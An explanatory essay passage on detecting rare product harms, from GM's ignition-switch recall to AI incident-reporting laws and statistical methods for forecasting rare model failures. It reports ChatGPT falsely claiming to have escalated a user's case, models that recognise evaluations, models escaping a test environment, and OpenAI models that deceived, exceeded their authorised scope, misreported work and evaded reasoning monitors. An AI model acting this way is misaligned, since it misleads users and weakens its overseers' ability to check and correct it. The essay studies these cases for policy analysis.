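GM was still slow to act on what it learned. Manufacturers have five days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, GM knew by the spring of 2012, about 20 months before the recall, that the switch could disable airbags. For part of that time, GM's dealers sold used cars with the faulty switch and certified them as safe. An independent regulator can't make up for a company that hides what it knows unless the regulator's own staff are looking hard for defects.

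### How many people died

When GM announced the recall, it knew of 13 deaths. It then set up a compensation fund, whose administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, approved claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries (CNNMoney, 2015). GM had acknowledged only 15 deaths by September 2015.

The true number of deaths is uncertain. Autoblog (2015) notes that the fund didn't carry out technical evaluations, so it may have paid for deaths that the switch didn't cause. Feinberg found that people in the car were at least partly responsible in 74% of the approved deaths, for example because they were drunk or speeding. The true number could also be higher, because the fund rejected 349 death claims and some families may never have applied.

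Even with 124 deaths, the failure was very rare for any one driver, with one death for every 21,000 cars. If each car made 1,000 trips a year for eight years, that is one death in about 170 million trips. A driver could own a Cobalt for years and consider it reliable. General Motors' slide *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014) lists only 23 allegations of airbag failure among 778,563 cars and puts the cost of a repair campaign at $41.3 million, or about $53 a car.

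The cheaper repair, fitting better keys to all 2.6 million cars, would have cost at most $2.6 million. Even if it had prevented only a tenth of the 124 deaths, it would have been very good value, at about $210,000 per life saved. Buyers didn't know about the defect, but if they had, they would surely have paid the extra dollar per car.

GM eventually paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, and the compensation fund paid out $594.5 million. Buyers penalized GM much less, if at all. Michigan Public (2015) reports that GM's American sales rose by 5.3% in 2014, the year of the scandal, although the whole market grew that year.

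### How often and how late the systems work

Both systems have faults, but they do things that buyers can't. Manufacturers have to report harm even when it embarrasses them. Regulators can see reports from every owner or patient and compare one company's product with another's. They can also order a remedy, such as a warning or a repair, even if sales never fall.

Both also rely on the product staying the same. A Vioxx tablet from 2004 had the same active ingredient as one from 1999, so five years of evidence applied to the same drug. In the Cobalt case, a single unrecorded change to the switch seriously hampered the investigation, and developers change their AI models far more often than GM changed its switches.

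These powers have led to many warnings, withdrawals and recalls. Nicholas Downing and his colleagues followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the FDA later issued a serious warning or safety announcement, or the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The first such action typically came 4.2 years after approval. In its reply to the auditors, NHTSA reported that its 1,060 investigations over a decade led to 1,889 recalls of more than 129 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. It had 28 screeners, analysts and investigators for this work, or about one for every 9.5 million vehicles on the road.

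About 70% of the investigations that NHTSA opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. This high rate partly reflects which cases the agency was willing to take. Staff told auditors that managers preferred investigations likely to end in a recall, and one manager worried that too many failures would make NHTSA lose credibility with manufacturers. In 2013, the agency declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and other light vehicles, and documented no reason for declining 18 of them. An agency that investigated more doubtful cases would have a lower success rate but would probably find more defects.

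NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in 2015. When the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) checked NHTSA's progress on an earlier set of recommendations, it found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but hadn't carried it out.

The delay was under a year for RotaShield, five years for Vioxx, and nearly 11 years from the first complaint about an Ion stalling to GM's recall. RotaShield's harm was found soonest, though it wasn't the most common of the three, because it was an unusual injury that came soon after a dose parents remembered. The harms from Vioxx and the Ion looked like ordinary heart attacks and car crashes. Recorded cases include only the harms that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay for all rare harms must be longer than those cases suggest.

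## Reporting systems for AI failures

As of December 2026, AI has no equivalent of the offices that collect reports of drug reactions and car defects. Some new laws require developers to report certain failures to governments, databases collect others from the news, and users can complain to the developer. These channels would probably pick up a disaster but could easily miss a fault that harms 24,000 people a week in separate incidents.

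### Laws written for catastrophes

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

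An incident qualifies if someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Any other incident must on its own kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

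In the running example, 1.25 million failures at $10,000 each cause $12.5 billion of harm a year, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Bad medical advice isn't on the list of behaviours, so even a fault that caused 51 deaths through advice to stop taking medication might not qualify. The law doesn't define loss of control, but a chatbot giving dangerous advice in an ordinary conversation probably wouldn't count.

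The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. In both states, a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.

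California and New York both exempt the individual reports from public-records law. Each state will give lawmakers an anonymised annual summary, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but a buyer could not use it to choose between developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single California fine is at most 0.2% of revenue.

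Lawmakers wrote these laws to learn quickly about catastrophic dangers, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not counting bad medical advice.

### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) deals more directly with ordinary users. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but a general assistant like ChatGPT could fall within the definition.

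From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

The number of referrals doesn't measure harm. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year, and one chatbot refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line while the other refers 1,000. The second chatbot is more dangerous, but its operator reports the smaller number. The law also limits the report to the listed information, so it won't include the number of users.

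An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required independent audits and a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law requires neither. That count would have been more useful, although it would have included both harmful replies and sensible ones, such as asking a distressed person whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

A user injured by a violation of the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Their injury would not appear in the operator's yearly report.

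### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Among reporting systems for AI failures, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to counting an injury to one person as an incident. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

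The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting form that follows the code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

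Bowen Wan died, allegedly after ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her medication. If a death like hers happened in France, OpenAI might have to report it. But OpenAI would first have to learn of the death and accept that its model may have led to it.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring and in medical devices, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). They usually have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone dies.

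This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. The amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments don't expressly postpone the reporting duty, but it probably has little effect until those rules apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a hiring system already on the market by December 2027 won't have to meet the requirements unless its provider substantially modifies it afterwards.

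| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Would one injured user count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe, serious deception by a model, or injury after loss of control or tampering | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary | Rarely |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary | Rarely |
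| California SB 243 | None, since the report is yearly | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Referral counts and protocols | Only as a referral |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No routine publication | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death | National authority or AI Office | No routine publication | Yes, if the harm is serious |

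The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect the developer's premises, demand access to those systems and order the developer to keep data. It could use these powers to investigate a rare harm across all of a developer's users, but only as part of enforcing the Act, and it is not required to search for such harms routinely.

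### What 346 incidents can tell us

Some failures that no law covers end up in public databases. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project whose editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. The European Commission wants its reporting to fit with the OECD's work, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

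Like online reviews, AI incident databases can show that a type of failure occurs but not how common it is. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that 346 AI incidents were recorded worldwide in 2025, and that ChatGPT was the tool named most often.

ChatGPT's users send about 3 billion messages a day, or 1.1 trillion a year. Even if all 346 incidents had involved ChatGPT, that would be one for every 3.2 billion messages. The actual failure rate could be much higher, because the count includes only failures that somebody noticed and publicised. The product in the running example fails 1.25 million times a year, so a database that recorded 346 of those failures would include only about one in 3,600.

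The count also mixes different kinds of events. It includes fraud with deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people), where the AI may have done what its user wanted. An entry might describe a single bad answer or a fault that affected thousands of people.

The count also doesn't show which product is most dangerous because, as CIOL points out, heavily used tools are more likely to appear in it. If one chatbot has a billion users and 100 recorded incidents, and another has 10 million users and five recorded incidents, the smaller one has five times as many per user. Even that comparison would be fair only if journalists were equally likely to report incidents involving either chatbot.

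### Allan Brooks tries to file a report

A user who recognises a failure and wants to report it can still be unsuccessful. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, the Canadian mentioned earlier, that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler later analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, and his *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that none of it was true.

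Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

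ChatGPT had made this up. It had no way to trigger a human review and could not see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. He got an automated message, then a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected and asked for the safety or legal team. Support replied that chatbots can make things up and suggested he give bad responses a thumbs-down. He wrote again with files of excerpts, but support still didn't engage with the details.

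This is one case from 2025, and Adler is sympathetic about the volume of messages OpenAI receives and the cost of handling them. But Brooks was an unusually good witness because he had recognised the failure, kept the evidence and complained repeatedly. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools flagged many of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company could have checked his account.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. Adler suggests giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them accurately. The chatbot could then direct a distressed user to a real reporting form.

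### Where a user can complain now

Users can rate a response, report a shared chat or write to the developer. In the European Union they can also use OpenAI's dedicated form, though most of the test reports mentioned earlier went unanswered.

California's SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York will have a similar channel. The definition of an incident is the same as for developers, so it excludes most individual injuries. The state offices must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. EU residents can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, and the AI Office can act on such complaints. Americans can complain to the Federal Trade Commission or their state's attorney general about unfair or deceptive business practices.

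Employees also have some protection under SB 53, which bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety incidents for telling the state's attorney general about a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. This could matter a lot for the largest dangers, since staff can see records that users can't. But the law wouldn't clearly protect someone who reported a pattern of bad medication advice.

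All these channels scatter the evidence. Ten people harmed by the same fault might write to a support desk, two regulators, a lawyer and a newspaper, and each recipient would think the case was isolated.

### Why a chatbot is harder to monitor than a drug

Unlike a drug's active ingredient, a chatbot can change overnight without notice. Suppose an update makes a one-in-a-million fault ten times as common, and the developer withdraws it after a week. The average rate for the year rises by only 17%, which an analyst could easily mistake for chance. A useful report would therefore have to identify the exact version, which users often can't see.

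Unlike a drug, a chatbot also has no standard dose. One user might have five interactions a week and another 500, so two products with the same number of injuries per user could have very different rates per interaction. Moore and colleagues found that the length of each conversation matters too.

Doctors routinely ask patients which medicines they take, and prescriptions appear in medical records. Doctors are much less likely to ask about conversations with a chatbot. If a patient overdoses after following a chatbot's advice, the hospital may record the overdose, but nothing in its files connects it to the advice.

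An investigator may also need to know who read the answer, because the same answer can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another.

AI developers often keep a full record of each conversation, which gives them a large advantage over drug regulators, who can't replay what happened inside a patient. A developer can rerun a conversation on a newer model to see whether the fault remains. If 20 people report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop a medicine suddenly, the developer can also search for the same behaviour in other conversations and estimate how often it occurs.

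The records have gaps because users delete chats, some business customers arrange for their data not to be stored, and anyone can run an openly released model on their own computer. The records also rarely show what happened after the user closed the app. Users could report those outcomes, while the records give the number of interactions.

### An adverse-event system for AI

In June 2025, a group of experts convened by California's governor recommended a reporting system for AI adverse events, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The California Legislature cited their report in SB 53 and adopted a version limited to critical safety incidents. A broader system would also accept reports of individual deaths, injuries and large financial losses.

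Such a system could find a one-in-a-million fault if people recognised the harm. In the running example, if one victim in 1,000 filed a report, the office would receive 1,250 reports a year about the same fault. The British method for detecting drug side effects can flag a possible side effect from three reports.

Cost is a fairly weak objection. Suppose one in 1,000 of 1.2 billion users files a report each year and staff spend five minutes on each report. Reading all 1.2 million reports would take about 55 people. At $150,000 per person, that is $8.3 million a year, or less than a cent per user. Investigating the worrying cases would cost more, but New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its office.

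The number of trivial reports would be a bigger problem. Only about one report in 1,000 would concern the dangerous fault, and the rest might be about refusals, rudeness or wrong homework answers. The form could begin by asking whether anyone died, needed medical care or lost a large sum, so that staff could analyse those reports separately. People could also use AI to write thousands of false reports about a company they dislike. The office could discourage this by asking for a link to the conversation, which the developer could check.

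The hardest objection is privacy. A conversation about suicidal thoughts or a failing marriage may be among the most sensitive records a person has, and it often describes other people who never agreed to share anything. The office could leave the conversations with the developers and ask them precise questions that they answer only with counts, much as the FDA does with medical records. It would then depend on the developers to count honestly, so it would need the power to check a sample of the conversations.

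Developers may also fear that every report will become evidence in a lawsuit. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That should ease the fear a little, although it doesn't stop a victim from suing.

To help buyers, the office would have to publish each developer's failure rate, using the same definitions for all. An industry-wide yearly total would not help a safer developer win customers.

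People who never recognise the harm would still not report it. To find these cases, the office would have to ask developers to search for particular behaviour that nobody had reported, such as replies that encourage people to stop prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor.

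## Failures too severe to learn from afterwards

Even a well-run reporting office would depend on reports from people who have already been harmed. This is tolerable for a fault that harms 24,000 people a week, because the first few reports could protect nearly everyone it would have harmed later. Developers also learn from cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits and bad publicity to prevent the next failure, but these come too late if the first failure does most of the damage.

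An AI failure can be too severe to learn from afterwards in two ways. A single mistake can cause a very large loss, for example if an AI agent with access to a power grid's controls shuts the grid down. Failures can also be correlated, so that everyone who relies on the same model gets the same wrong answer on the same day.

### Ten thousand small losses or one large one

The three products in the table have the same expected harm but very different records. The table assumes that losses occur independently and at a constant average rate.

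| | 10,000 losses of $10,000 a year | One $100 million loss a year | One $100 billion loss every 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm in most years | $98 million to $102 million | $0 to $300 million | $0 |
| Chance of a year without a loss | Practically zero | 37% | 99.9% |
| Loss-free period that would rule out this rate | 2.6 hours | 3 years | 3,000 years |

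If the developer of the first product halves its failure rate, losses fall from about 830 a month to about 420, which is obvious to anyone who can see the total. If the developer of the second product halves its rate, the chance of a year without a loss rises only from 37% to 61%. A customer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the developer had made this improvement would be just 62% confident of it after a year without a loss.

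Dollar for dollar, a market may well react more strongly to the second product than to the first. The 10,000 victims of the first product may never notice what happened, while hardly anyone overlooks a loss of $100 million, and the victim can afford investigators and lawyers. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital placed many unintended share orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. It needed a rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year. Other trading firms then had a strong reason to check their own software.

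The rest of the industry survived Knight's mistake, so it could learn from it. A failure of the third product may leave nobody able to do so. Over a 30-year career, a manager at its developer would have a 97% chance of never seeing the failure, so money spent on preventing it would nearly always look wasted. If the failure did happen, the developer probably couldn't pay for the harm, which further weakens its incentive to be careful.

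Fixing faults as they appear does little to prevent the rarest and most severe failures. A developer that removed every fault after its first occurrence would soon eliminate the causes of small losses and eventually those of most $100 million losses. Its record would improve each year, but a $100 billion failure would remain as likely as before unless it shared a cause with a fault the developer had already fixed.

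### One model for everyone

Suppose 10,000 pharmacies use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs it $10,000. If the failures are independent, about 100 pharmacies have one each year, at different times, and their customers can go elsewhere. If all the pharmacies depend on the same model and fail together, a failure happens once a century on average, but it hits all 10,000 on the same day and costs them $100 million in total.

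Each pharmacy's expected loss is $100 a year in both situations, so even a pharmacist who knew the risk exactly would pay no more to avoid the second than the first. The extra harm falls on patients who can't find a working pharmacy, so the price wouldn't reflect it even if buyers were better informed. A pharmacy could reduce that harm by choosing a less popular model, but it would pay any extra cost itself and gain only some extra business on the day the others failed.

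Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues more generally that market forces are unlikely to address catastrophic risks from AI, because the organisations that build it don't bear the costs of diffuse harm to society. The title refers to Nassim Taleb's term "black swan", meaning a rare, extreme event that seems predictable only in hindsight.

*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum essay, compares relying on AI to Ireland's reliance on the potato, which seemed an ideal crop until blight struck. It also points out that AI systems increasingly depend on one another. A chatbot might find a web page based on another model's summary of a forecast, and a third model may have helped write the forecasting software. The essay offers analogies but does not measure how often models fail together.

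A correlated failure is easy to notice when it stops the software from working, but a wrong answer shared by many assistants may be harder to notice than an isolated one. A user who checks the answer against a colleague's assistant will get the same answer and may take this as confirmation.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

If society can't wait for these failures to happen, someone has to estimate their probability beforehand. Random sampling is impractical for the rarest ones, since finding 100 cases of a one-in-a-billion failure would take about 100 billion trials.

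Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query. A model's output is partly random, so the same query might get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one once. An ordinary test would run the query once and almost certainly record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead measure the query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question, which here is 0.001. They can estimate this by running the query many times. If they define the behaviour as one specific reply, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation.

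To forecast how much riskier the worst query will be in a larger set, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with the probability, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half.

The score is useful because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. If the scores follow this pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. The score of the riskiest of *n* queries is roughly the value of ψ at which that share is 1/*n*. Setting the line equal to log(1/*n*) puts this score at −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which rises by the same amount every time *n* is multiplied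 by ten. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in their test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

The table shows an invented example. The developer has tested 1,000 queries and extends the line from there.

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.03 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
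| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

No query in the test had more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing the failure, but the developer could forecast that a million queries would probably include one with about a one-in-60 chance of causing it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information that the models should refuse. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their test sizes, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler baseline that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

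The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer that underestimates a risk may release a dangerous model. The new method's forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The researchers also forecast misaligned choices, such as avoiding a shutdown. They gave a model multiple-choice questions under thousands of different standing instructions. In tests where no instructions had yet made the model prefer the misaligned answer, they forecast how often other instructions would. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

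Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The running example requires extrapolating over more than seven, from 1,000 test queries to 24 billion weekly interactions. They think the same line could extend that far, but ten noisy points determine its slope, and any error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate the further the line extends.

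The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers try another approach when one fails. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which Anthropic has long since replaced. Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the line drawn from its test results starts in the wrong place.

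### Cheaper estimates in 2026

Several groups worked in 2026 on estimating how often rare failures occur using fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 attempts would miss a failure that rare 95% of the time.

Another approach divides a rare event into stages. If a failure requires five steps, and each has a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is one in 100,000. A tester can measure each step with a few hundred trials. Previously, experts had to define the stages by hand, which is difficult for something as vague as a conversation turning dangerous. *SCARCE* (2026) learns them from data. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea while the model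 is writing, repeatedly shifting computation towards the unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the failure.

These methods estimate probabilities rather than search for the worst thing a model can do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search can show where and how a model fails without showing how likely the failure is. A developer needs that probability to decide whether a fault will ever matter in practice, and it depends on which queries the developer expects people to send.

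Provoking failures can be dangerous. In summer 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and breached the company Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns about methods that deliberately cause many failures during testing, and tries instead to train agents whose worst cases are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks.

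### Estimating risk without a failing example

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without producing one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that causes large-scale harm. Even billions of trials might not include a project that triggers such a suggestion, so the researchers want to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure.

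Suppose the assistant makes a catastrophic suggestion only when three internal features are active at once, and each is active in one interaction out of 1,000. A tester could measure how often each feature is active in ordinary use. If the features are independent, all three are active together in one interaction out of a billion, so the tester can estimate the failure rate without having seen a failure.

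The independence assumption could be badly wrong. If one interaction in 100,000 is an unusual kind of request that activates all three features together, the failure is 10,000 times as common as the tester thinks. The researchers therefore try to model how features vary together. One of their methods approximates the activity in the network's first layer with a multidimensional bell curve, calculates the best-fitting curve for the next layer, and so on up to the output.

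Estimating a model's probability of causing a catastrophe could help identify one that only pretends to be safe. Such a model might behave well in every test, but it would probably have a small chance of misjudging whether it was being tested. That chance would make its estimated probability of catastrophe higher than an honest model's, even if no tester ever caught it.

The Alignment Research Center has admitted that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an established technique that tests risky inputs more often than they occur and corrects for this in the estimate. It also doesn't know how to build a detector that would reliably recognise a catastrophic suggestion. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported progress on a simpler problem, calculating a network's average output without running it on many inputs. But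 the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, so it is a long way from estimating the risk of a commercial chatbot.

### From rare errors to rare misaligned acts

A sceptic of the market argument can apply the arithmetic of rare errors to misaligned acts, where an AI system pursues something its developer and user don't want. An agent that oversteps its instructions once in 10 million tasks looks perfectly obedient to nearly every buyer, even if one such act could be catastrophic.

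Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance, so it would have to take them deliberately. That would distinguish them from errors and, in one respect, make the market's problem worse. A system that misbehaves deliberately can wait for an opportunity, and every copy of the model may have the same tendency, so the failures could be correlated.

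Market pressure may still help prevent some of these failures. A tendency to deceive or exceed permission may show up often in minor forms, such as an agent claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Buyers dislike this, and testers can find it. If developers fix it by removing the underlying tendency, rather than teaching the model to hide it, they may also prevent rare catastrophes.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

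On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

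The developer made this decision before any buyer had the model to complain about, which is good evidence that a developer can act before its customers are harmed. The decision also went against a feature that customers want, because GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less prone to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope.

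OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An agent that acts without permission and misreports its work would probably annoy business customers within days. A less obedient successor would also have undermined OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it had advertised less than four weeks earlier in *GPT-6 Astra* as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

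OpenAI also faced political pressure. In the preceding days, it had disclosed that its models had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, and executives from several AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI had investors to reassure as well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year.

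Some of the people involved presumably also wanted to prevent harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. But the commercial and political reasons were probably enough on their own, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without them.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had added two other models to its range the previous week and promised more soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision and days before its rival Anthropic was due to list its shares.

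In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, although the fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2. OpenAI also found it better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Outsiders can't easily tell how much better a model has to be to meet OpenAI's standard, or whether that standard changes when a rival is about to make news.

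GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were common enough for OpenAI's staff to find. The public accounts give no rate, but a fault that testers see repeatedly is probably much more frequent than one in a million. The episode supports the market argument when misalignment shows up in testing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have found, or delayed a release over, a failure that no tester had seen.

A very valuable developer has a strong financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy it, regardless of what its buyers notice. Suppose a delay costs OpenAI $1.25 billion and a catastrophe would wipe out its $1.25 trillion valuation. The delay is worthwhile for shareholders if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 1,000. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and the delay costs society no more than it costs OpenAI, a reduction of one in 8,000 is enough to make the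 delay worthwhile for society. If the reduction is between those two figures, shareholders would gain from a release that society would rather postpone. Forecasts that are often wrong by a factor of ten can't reliably show whether delaying a model would meet either threshold.

Developers have at least begun to make such forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. If a developer ever held back a profitable model because of a forecast alone, that would be much stronger evidence for the optimists than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.
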